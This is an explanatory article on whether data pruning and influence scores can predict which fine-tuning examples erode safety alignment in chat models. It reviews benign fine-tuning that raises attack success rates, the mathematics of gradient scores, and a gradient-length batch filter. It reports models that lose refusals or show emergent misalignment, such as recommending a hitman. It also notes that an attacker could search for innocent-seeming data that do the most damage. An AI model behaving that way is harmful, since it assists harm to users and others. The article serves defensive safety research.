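# Can data pruning scores predict which training examples erode alignment?

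## What importance scores measure and what it means to erode alignment

Data pruning means deleting part of a dataset before training a machine-learning model on it, with the deletions chosen so that the model loses little or no accuracy. Researchers developed it to save computing time, mostly on image classifiers. It relies mainly on a numerical score for each training example that estimates how much the example matters to learning.

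Businesses and researchers routinely train finished chat models further on their own data. This often makes the models more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the data contain nothing harmful. A minority of the examples may cause most of this effect, but reading through the data won't reveal which ones. If a data pruning score could find them with little compute, developers could delete them and train on the rest. Whether existing scores can do this depends first on what they measure.

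### Pruning a dataset by score

*Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) breaks a typical pruning experiment into three steps. The experimenter ranks the training examples by a score, removes a growing share of them in that order, and retrains the model on the rest, each time measuring its accuracy on held-out test data. The experiment also needs a baseline of models trained after the same number of examples were removed at random. Many datasets are so repetitive that a model still performs adequately after random deletion, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that a score is useful unless it is compared with the loss from random deletion.

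One of the best-known scores comes from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. Training normally runs through the dataset many times (each pass is an epoch), so the network meets every example again and again. At each meeting they checked whether the network classified the example correctly. A forgetting event is a meeting at which the network gets wrong what it got right the time before:

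forgetting count = number of meetings t where the answer was right at t − 1 and wrong at t

Examples that the network never learns get an infinite count for sorting. "Unforgettable" examples are those the network learns once and never forgets. Toneva and colleagues found that 31.3% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as planes, frogs and trucks, were unforgettable in all five training runs. They could remove 30% of the dataset, starting with the least forgotten photographs, and keep roughly the accuracy of the full set, while random deletions lowered accuracy much sooner.

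A forgetting count takes a long training run to collect. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted something available after a few epochs, and proposed two scores. GraNd rests on the gradient, a long list of numbers that gives, for every adjustable weight in the network, how the error on one example would respond to a small change in that weight. Training uses gradients to decide how to move the weights, so an example with a long gradient pulls hard on the network. The score is the expected length:

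GraNd(x, y) = E ‖g(x, y)‖₂

The input is x, its correct label is y, and g is the gradient of the loss (the training error) at a chosen moment in training. The double bars stand for ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and E for an average over training runs that start from different random weights. The other score, EL2N, skips the gradient and looks only at how wrong the prediction is:

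EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the photograph shows a dog, so that y = (0, 1, 0). A few epochs into training, one network outputs (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The error is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and its length is √(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) = √0.14, or about 0.37. A second network, with a different random start, outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its error has length √0.78, or about 0.88. Averaged over these two runs, the photograph's EL2N is about 0.63, on a scale from 0 to √2 (about 1.41). Now suppose someone mislabelled the photograph as a horse, and a network outputs (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The network classifies the picture correctly, but the error is (0.05, 0.9, −0.95) and its length is about 1.31. The mislabelled photograph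 therefore ranks near the top, among the difficult photographs that the network has most to learn from.

In 2021, Paul and colleagues computed EL2N at epoch 20 of a 200-epoch schedule, averaged it over ten runs, discarded the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10, and trained fresh networks on the other half. Test accuracy was slightly higher than with the full dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they could drop a quarter of the examples and lose at most about 1% in accuracy. They kept the number of training steps fixed whatever the size of the dataset, so the experiment showed that half the images in CIFAR-10 were dispensable, but not that training needed only half the computation. They also reported that GraNd worked before any training, but withdrew that result because it came from a software bug.

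Freese and Theunissen later reran the comparison with forgetting counts and EL2N and found a smaller benefit. About 40% of CIFAR-10 could be removed with negligible loss of accuracy, but removing the same amount at random was only about two percentage points worse. When they pruned nearly everything, randomly chosen examples made a better training set than the top-scoring ones. When they scrambled 30% of the labels, pruning in the usual order badly hurt accuracy, because the mislabelled examples had the highest scores and stayed in the dataset longest. Reversing the order prevented most of that loss. So even for image classification accuracy, which these scores were designed for, a high score can mark an example worth keeping or one worth deleting.

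### Scores with a target and scores without one

Forgetting counts, GraNd and EL2N are difficulty scores that describe how hard or how important an example is for learning in general. None of the three formulas refers to a particular behaviour of the model. In pruning papers, an "important" example is one that is important for test accuracy.

An influence score estimates how much a chosen property of the model would change if one example counted for more or less in training. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) calls this property the "behavior of interest". It can be any quantity that is computable from the model's weights and changes smoothly with them, such as the loss on a set of test questions or a measure of how readily the model gives harmful advice. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) gives the simplest version, in which an example's influence is the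 change in a chosen measurement after retraining without that example. Retraining a language model once per example would take too much compute, so practical methods approximate the answer, typically by measuring how closely the example's gradient and the behavior's gradient point in the same direction.

The two families of scores can disagree. For example, a user in two training examples might ask how to get into a neighbour's house, with one reply refusing and the other explaining how to pick the lock. If both replies are about equally unexpected for the model, their gradients can have about the same length, and GraNd will then give them similar scores. An influence score with refusal as its target should give them opposite signs. GraNd cannot separate an example that strengthens refusals from one that weakens them, because it uses only the gradient's length, which has no sign.

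Difficulty scores still have an advantage, because they don't require anyone to define a target behaviour in advance, with prompts and a way to grade the answers. An influence score does, and it is only as relevant as its target. If the target is accuracy in arithmetic, the score has nothing to do with safety, and if it is refusal of requests about weapons, the score may miss damage to honesty. A difficulty score could also still work if a model's safety behaviour is so delicate that any large change to the weights disrupts it. In that case, the examples that change the weights most will do the most harm, whatever they contain.

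That story needs its own evidence, though, and most of the confusion on this subject comes from treating evidence for one family of scores as evidence for the other. GraNd and influence functions are both called "gradient-based", so someone who reads that gradient-based scores can find the training data behind a misbehaving model may well conclude that GraNd can, even though the experiment used a score defined in terms of the misbehaviour.

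### What fine-tuning does to a safety-trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of it. They then train the model to behave as an assistant, and this stage includes safety training. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies to sample requests, including refusals of harmful ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Alignment here means the extent to which the model behaves as its developers intend.

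Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller dataset, usually pairs of requests and replies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ that makes

the sum over all examples of −log p(reply | request; θ + Δθ)

as small as possible. In words: adjust the weights until the model finds the given replies likely. The sum has no term for keeping old behaviour intact, so whether refusals survive is left to chance, or to whatever the dataset happens to contain.

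The usual yardstick for refusals is the attack success rate. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it as

attack success rate = harmful test requests that receive an unsafe answer ÷ all harmful test requests

with another language model as the judge of what is unsafe. Qi and colleagues built a widely used set of such requests, 330 of them, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. They had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm and counted the share of answers with a 5. They call this the harmfulness rate, and it amounts to an attack success rate with a strict threshold.

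In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models for a single epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% (one request out of 330) to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. With Dolly, another everyday instruction set, the rates rose to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. This fine-tuning was benign, with no harmful content and no bad intent. Fine-tuning on a hundred deliberately harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate much further, to 91.8%. But the benign result is more awkward for anyone hoping to protect a model by screening its training data, because moderation filters look for harmful content and these datasets contain none. Qi and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker might search for the innocent-seeming data that do the most damage, which are the same data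 a defender would need to find.

The effect also appears in newer models. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. That was with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and the result depends heavily on the training method. LoRA, a very common method that takes less compute, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at the rank of 32 that Guo and colleagues used trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With LoRA, 100 examples lowered the attack success rate to 2.4%, while 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

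The 75.4% probably overstates what a careful user would see. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate (larger steps per update) and smaller batches than Meta's official recipe, and Qi and colleagues had already found that both choices worsen the loss of safety. The same run cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by a fifth, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged general ability as well as refusals. The attack success rate changed much more, rising twelvefold.

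Fine-tuning seems to weaken the model's habit of refusing, not its ability to recognise harm. After the 100-example run, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost all trace of its safety training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that take speech and sound as input, where fine-tuning suppresses refusal but the models can still detect harmful content. Alignment erosion therefore means a measured loss of safety behaviour after further training, and does not imply that the model has forgotten anything.

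Besides losing refusals, a model can develop emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour far outside their subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it recommended a hitman to someone tired of her husband. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without the broad misbehaviour. An attack success rate can therefore miss emergent misalignment, and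 a score that predicts one form of erosion may fail to predict the other.

Emergent misalignment is also harder to measure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a change as emergent misalignment only if both the prompt and the bad content fall outside the training subject and the change is not just a loss of competence. They note that most studies use between fewer than ten and about fifty questions, and that the rates vary with the questions, the judge and the threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Earlier work had reported that models recovered quickly after a little retraining on good data, but this recovery largely disappeared once Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for reply length. A score that merely ranks examples by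 reply length could therefore be mistaken for one that ranks them by harm.

### The question

In both the benign and the emergent case, training examples need to be ranked by how much damage they do, because sorting them into good and bad may not separate them. Every example looks innocent in the benign case, and every example may be bad in the emergent case. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses sets of 6,000 pieces of wrong advice, including one set about careers, and studies whether some pieces do more harm than others.

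Damage to alignment is measurable only for groups of examples. With 330 test requests, the smallest visible change in the attack success rate is 0.3 percentage points, and a single training example among thousands will rarely shift it that far. The natural check is therefore a ranked-subset test, which trains separate models on the top, middle and bottom of a score's ranking and compares whether their loss of safety follows the ranking.

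The score must also beat random choice, which is hard after benign fine-tuning. If 100 random Alpaca examples are enough to take a model to 75%, the examples a score ranks highest can't do much more damage. Deleting those examples may not help, either. A hundred examples may badly damage a model's alignment when it trains on them alone, yet removing them from a set of 5,000 may change nothing, because the remaining 4,900 do the same damage. The removal-and-retrain test measures the effect of deletion by removing the examples the score singles out, training again, and comparing the result with a model that lost the same number at random. Of the two tests, this one is more relevant to anyone who wants to protect a model by filtering.

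Finally, the ranking has to stay the same when the training setup changes. A score comes from particular training runs on one dataset and one model, but its users will train again with a different random seed, add or drop data, and quite possibly compute the scores on a small model to save money before training a large one. If any of these changes reorders the examples, the filter deletes the wrong ones.

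## What the mathematics says a gradient score can predict

An influence score needs a target that changes smoothly with the weights. The attack success rate doesn't, because it counts answers that either pass or fail. A safety loss can replace it, such as the average of −log p(refusal | request) over a set of harmful requests. This loss is low when the model assigns high probability to refusals, so an example does damage if training on it raises the loss.

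### The effect of one step

Let S(θ) be the safety loss at weights θ, g_S its gradient, and g_z the gradient of the ordinary training loss on example z. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights against g_z:

θ′ = θ − η g_z

If the step is small, the safety loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement:

S(θ′) − S(θ) ≈ g_S · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_S · g_z)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, a training step on z also makes refusals more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

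*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derived this for the loss on any test example. Its score, TracIn, adds up the one-step effects over every step that used z, with the sign flipped so that a positive score means a lower loss. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, so the estimate is good for one small step. Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so the working version of TracIn uses gradients at a few saved checkpoints, which may make it less accurate, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

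### Length without direction

An inner product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle φ between the gradients:

S(θ′) − S(θ) ≈ −η ‖g_S‖ ‖g_z‖ cos φ

The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the safety loss can't rise or fall by more than η‖g_S‖‖g_z‖. GraNd measures ‖g_z‖, which sets this limit, but not cos φ, which determines whether the loss rises or falls.

Paul and colleagues justified GraNd with a bound of the same kind. Removing an example from a training step changes how fast the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient length. The constant is the same for every training example, so gradient length alone ranks the bounds. They added in a footnote that the converse doesn't hold, because large gradients can cancel out and contribute little. A low GraNd score therefore means that the example can't have had much effect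 on anything at that point in training, including refusals. A high score is compatible with great harm, great benefit or no effect.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1. Example A has the gradient (0.2, 3). Its inner product with the safety gradient is 0.2, so a training step on A lowers the safety loss by 0.02. Example B has the gradient (−1, 0), so a step on it raises the safety loss by 0.1. A's gradient is about three times as long as B's (3.01 against 1), but nearly all of that length comes from the second weight, which does not affect the safety loss here. A filter that deleted the example with the larger gradient would therefore delete A and keep B, the example that raises the safety loss.

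Real models have billions of weights, and two directions in such a space are usually almost perpendicular. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared examples' gradients with a safety-related direction across all the weights and found cosines of about 0.006. At that angle, an example's effect is less than a hundredth of the maximum possible for a gradient of its length, so small differences in angle can easily outweigh large differences in length.

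### An example's influence on itself

There is one target for which length is the right thing to measure. If the test example is z itself, the inner product becomes g_z · g_z, and one step lowers the loss on z by about

η ‖g_z‖²

Garima and colleagues call the sum of these terms self-influence. They used it to find labelling errors that they had introduced into CIFAR-10 by switching 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability. The top fifth of the self-influence ranking contained more than 80% of the altered images.

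Despite its name, self-influence belongs with the difficulty scores. At a single checkpoint of a single run, it ranks examples in the same order as gradient length, because it is the square of that length and squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers. Small differences appear only when values are combined. GraNd averages lengths over several runs, while self-influence adds squared lengths over the checkpoints of one run, which gives more weight to occasional large values. An example with lengths 1 and 5 has a lower mean than one with lengths 3.5 and 3.5 (3 against 3.5), but a higher mean square (13 against 12.25).

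### Allowing for the rest of the data

The one-step formula also leaves out how the rest of the dataset responds. If training on z pulls the weights somewhere that makes the other examples harder to fit, later steps will pull them back. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from statistics to deep learning, take this into account:

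influence of z on S = −g_Sᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

This is the rate at which the safety loss changes as z counts for more in training, once the weights have settled again. Multiplying it by −1/n estimates the effect of deleting z from a training set of n examples. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. These points largely undo a push to the weights in a direction where the loss curves steeply, but a push in a direction where the loss is nearly flat has a large lasting effect.

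The Hessian correction can change whether an example appears to help or harm safety. Suppose the Hessian in the two-weight model has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and example A's influence is +2.8, so A now harms safety. A pushes the second weight down hard, and the other examples then fit best if the first weight rises, which raises the safety loss. B's influence is +1, so A is now the worse of the two. If the off-diagonal entries are −1 instead, A's influence is −3.2, which makes it strongly beneficial. Koh and Liang found the same kind of error in a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, although many were harmful.

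The exact formula is impractical to compute for language models, because H would have about 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but fine-tuning often stops after a single pass through the data.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is a compressed approximation of the Hessian, H. It builds each layer's part of H separately from two much smaller matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other summarising the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the curvature along each of the resulting directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 50 million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for influence functions,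 and the first to compute them for language models with at least 810 million parameters. In a later comparison on a very small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that EK-FAC offered the best balance of accuracy and computing time. One other method gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples.

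Gradient cosine similarity takes even less compute. It drops the Hessian and both gradient lengths, keeping only cos φ. Paulo and colleagues computed it only at the last checkpoint, after compressing the gradients with random matrices. Dropping the lengths helps in practice because short replies tend to produce large gradients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that without normalisation their directional score favoured examples with short replies, which didn't always do more damage.

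Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, also leave out the curvature correction because they need only a ranking, not exact effects. That reason is incomplete, since the correction can change the ranking too, as it did for A and B. A better reason is that EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity when Paulo and colleagues used both to filter bad advice. Leaving out the correction also saves considerable computation. Reddy and colleagues, who computed gradients in only the last four blocks of the network, processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

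### Where the approximation breaks

All these scores extrapolate from gradients at one or a few settings of the weights, but fine-tuning updates the weights hundreds or thousands of times. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a model trained on harmful data. At first, this distance grew from 0 to 6, while a safety rating of the model's answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the rating fell below 1. A weight change of the same size in this direction can therefore be nearly harmless early in training and very damaging later.

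Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation based on curvature. They assume that the starting model is already at its best on safety. At such a point g_S is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no damage from any example, and what remains is the second-order term:

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Δθ is the total movement of the weights, and F (the Fisher information matrix) describes how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts respond to movement in each direction. They argue that F is large in only a few directions. Fine-tuning may begin perpendicular to all of them, but its gradient turns as the weights move, which bends the path into the sensitive directions. Movement in those directions grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at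 least as fast as t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply it by at least sixteen.

The second-order term supports GraNd more than the first-order term does. It can't be negative, so a step in either direction along a sensitive axis does harm, and a longer gradient in the same direction does more. But only the gradient's component along sensitive axes counts. If only the first weight is sensitive, A contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and B contributes 1² = 1, so B does 25 times as much damage as A even though its gradient is a third as long.

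The evidence for this theory is partial. Springer and colleagues measured how much the weight changes from seven datasets overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the safer ones under full fine-tuning, but showed no clear relation to damage under LoRA. They did not compute the term that bends the path because it required too much computation. Still, the theory fits a result that is hard to explain with first-order scores. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety weakened refusals about as much as fine-tuning on those that conflicted most.

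The optimizer can also make these predictions wrong. The ideal form of TracIn assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. A would then lower the safety loss by 0.1 and B would raise it by 0.1, so the threefold difference in gradient length would have no effect. Garima and colleagues acknowledge that their formula needs changing for Adam, although the first-order reasoning still holds for small steps once the true update replaces −ηg_z. Bach, Paulo, Wang and their colleagues all trained with Adam or its variant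 AdamW.

An example's effect also depends on which other examples are present. First-order effects add up within one batch but not over a whole run, because each example's gradient is computed at weights that earlier examples have already changed. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-copies probably changes nothing, even though together the copies matter a great deal.

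Freese and Theunissen found a case of this when they pruned almost the entire training set. Models trained on the few lowest-scoring examples did better than models trained on the few highest-scoring ones, although low scores were supposed to mark dispensable examples. They attribute this to redundancy, because an easy, typical example adds little while hundreds like it remain but becomes valuable when they are gone. They measured accuracy on image and synthetic data, so applying this to refusals is an inference, but the mechanism isn't specific to images. A filter that scored examples by the effect of deleting each one alone could therefore keep a group of near-copies that together weaken refusals.

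### Could size predict damage anyway?

Gradient size could still predict damage in practice. In the first-order formula, gradient length would rank examples correctly if cos φ were negative and roughly equal for all of them. Bach and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. A gradient is large where the model's predictions are far from the reply in the dataset, and they suggest that this happens where alignment training moved the model away from its pretrained behavior. Training on such examples would then undo the alignment training, and the examples with the largest gradients would undo the most.

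They ran a preliminary test on 500 examples from Dolly. For each example, they computed the cosine between its gradient and the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. In one last-layer component of a Qwen2.5 model (7 billion parameters in the main text, 1.5 billion in the appendix), the cosine averaged 0.119 for the fifth of examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for the middle fifth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clearest positive case was 0.104 against 0.102. The middle layers of both models showed no effect.

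These differences are small, and the sign of the cosine is a bigger problem. Gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, so under Bach and colleagues' definition, a positive cosine means that a training step takes those weights further from the pretrained model, whereas the explanation requires them to move closer. Unless the published definition has the sign reversed, this test counts against the explanation, even though training on large-gradient examples did shift the models' outputs towards the pretrained model's.

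An example may also have a large gradient because its reply is much shorter than what a chat model usually writes. When Bach and colleagues audited 10,000 Dolly examples, replies in the large-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the lowest. Many were for classification tasks and short factual questions, which a chat model tends to answer with a paragraph. This wordiness may well come from the same training that taught the model to refuse, so a large gradient could reflect a real change from the pretrained model that has nothing to do with safety.

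Researchers could run better tests. One would compare each reply's likelihood before and after the training stage that taught refusals, and check whether the large-gradient examples are the ones this stage made less likely. Another would measure the inner product between the safety gradient and Adam's actual update, and check whether its sign consistently indicates harm for the examples with the largest gradients. The most direct test would fine-tune models on groups of examples that are matched on reply length and differ only in gradient size. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples chosen by gradient size, but their groups also differed in reply length.

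## Fine-tuning on ordinary data chosen by gradient size

Bach and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of a pruning-style score on safety. They used Dolly, which has about 15,000 examples, and two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each example, they computed the length of the loss gradient at the chat model's starting weights θ₀:

G(x, y) = ‖g(x, y; θ₀)‖₂

This score is GraNd without the average over runs. Pruning papers average it because each of their runs starts from different random weights, but here every run starts from the same chat model.

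They then fine-tuned each model separately on three groups of 3,000 examples: the fifth of Dolly with the largest gradients, the fifth closest to the median, and a random fifth. All runs had the same settings and made three passes through the data. To measure safety, they sent each model the 520 harmful requests in a collection called AdvBench and had another model, Llama Guard 3, judge the answers. The attack success rates were:

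| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

In both models, the attack success rate was highest after training on the examples with the largest gradients, lower after training on random examples, and lowest after training on examples with gradients near the median. Training on the largest-gradient examples multiplied the rate by 8.8 on Qwen and 4.7 on Llama, while training on the median group multiplied it by 2.8 and 1.5. The increase given in the paper's text for the median group, 1.5 to 2 times, is too low for Qwen. Compared with random examples, the largest-gradient examples gave about 1.5 times the rate, and the median group gave about half.

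On average, only a fifth of a random sample comes from the large-gradient group. Yet the rate for random data is about halfway between the other two rates, so that fifth may cause much of the harm, although examples outside both groups could also have contributed. The rates have no error margins, and on Qwen the gap between random and large-gradient data is about 30 of the 520 requests.

### How far a model can move before refusals fail

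Bach and colleagues also measured how much disturbance each model's refusals could withstand, using a method from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. Peng and colleagues picked a random direction d in the space of weights, scaled it layer by layer to the size of the model's own weights, and measured the attack success rate as they moved the model along it:

f(α) = attack success rate at θ + αd

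In all four open models tested, the attack success rate stayed close to its original value for small α, then rose sharply, almost like a step. The safe region is called the safety basin. Exam scores, which measure general ability, were highest at the original weights and declined gradually. The VISAGE score is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate over random moves, excluding points where safety has failed completely. A higher score means that refusals survive more disturbance.

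Bach and colleagues found the same order with a second measurement, VISAGE. On Qwen, the score fell from 78.5 to 65.5 after training on examples with gradients near the median size, to 57.0 with random examples, and to 48.8 with the largest-gradient examples. On Llama, it fell from 67.7 to 59.3, 52.8 and 48.9, respectively.

The basin suggests how gradient size could matter regardless of direction, because examples that push the weights further bring the model closer to the basin's edge. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B kept an average AdvBench safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 shifted every weight. From this result, the paper derives a minimum level of safety, under the same noise, that depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

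A minimum of this kind limits the damage but does not predict it. Fine-tuning doesn't move weights in random directions. Peng and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning path is nearly perpendicular to any randomly chosen direction, so they had to plot it along the line from the first checkpoint to the last. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples took Llama-2-7B-Chat out of the basin. When they added 100 safe examples, the model stayed inside despite training for twice as many epochs, because the data pushed the weights somewhere else.

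### The pull back toward the pretrained model

Bach and colleagues use the elasticity hypothesis to explain why large-gradient examples should erode alignment. This hypothesis, from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is that aligned models tend to return toward their pretrained behavior when further training disturbs them.

The argument treats a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller new one. As the new dataset grows, the model compresses both of the older ones less well, and the loss is inversely proportional to their size:

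size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for both

The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches more. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model is trained on the pretraining, alignment and new data together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data.

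Their experiments give the idea some support. They fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three parts, saved a checkpoint after each part, and then trained checkpoints to imitate one another. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the closest two losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. In a second experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster.

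Because this second experiment used unsafe answers, it is a poor guide to benign fine-tuning, and later results are mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained further on benign data showed no sign of elasticity, and their misalignment rates generally stayed the same. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that had returned to their original behavior still assigned more probability to their earlier fine-tuning data than the base model did, which a pull toward pretraining can't explain by itself.

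Ji and colleagues theorize about whole datasets and don't identify which examples trigger the pull. Bach and colleagues address this by proposing that large-gradient examples undo alignment training. To test this, they used KL divergence to measure how far each fine-tuned model's outputs were from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model. KL divergence is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ.

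| Model and training examples | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from original chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, near median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama, near median | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The order of the groups fits the hypothesis in both models, but on Qwen the large-gradient and random groups differ by only 0.01 in their divergence from the pretrained model. Bach and colleagues don't report the divergence between the pretrained model and the chat model before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the original gap any group closed. Even after fine-tuning on the large-gradient group, Llama was still much closer to the chat model than to the pretrained one. A change of style could also produce this pattern, if a model that learns to answer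 tersely loses some of its chat-model manner along with its refusals.

The evidence from gradient directions is weaker, even apart from the doubt about its sign. In selected parts of the last layer, the correlation between an example's gradient length and its gradient's cosine with the direction back to the pretrained weights ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. Length therefore accounts for 3% to 17% of the variation in that cosine. Across all of Llama's last-layer weights, the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Bach and colleagues note that their filter uses only gradient length.

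Guo and colleagues offer a rival explanation that depends less on the choice of examples. They measured how strongly each layer of a fine-tuned model favored words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. They conclude that almost any data can disturb the link between recognizing harm and refusing. On this view, the choice of examples affects how severe the damage is but doesn't prevent it. The median group fits this view, since it contained no large-gradient examples and fine-tuning on it still nearly tripled Qwen's attack success rate.

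### Filtering while the model trains

Bach and colleagues used their finding to filter each training batch. Their filter computes each example's loss and drops any example whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68%. It then computes gradient lengths for the remaining examples and keeps those with lengths closest to the median for training, up to a fifth of the original batch. The extra gradient calculations lengthened an epoch on one H100 GPU from 14.4 to 21.6 minutes.

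They tested the filter on four tasks in sequence: Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Dolly came first because they wanted to reduce excessive refusals, so some weakening was intentional. They used LoRA, one epoch per task and three random seeds, and averaged the AdvBench attack success rate over the checkpoints after each task. They also tried a version that selected the examples with the smallest gradients.

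| Model | All data | Random selection | Near median | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

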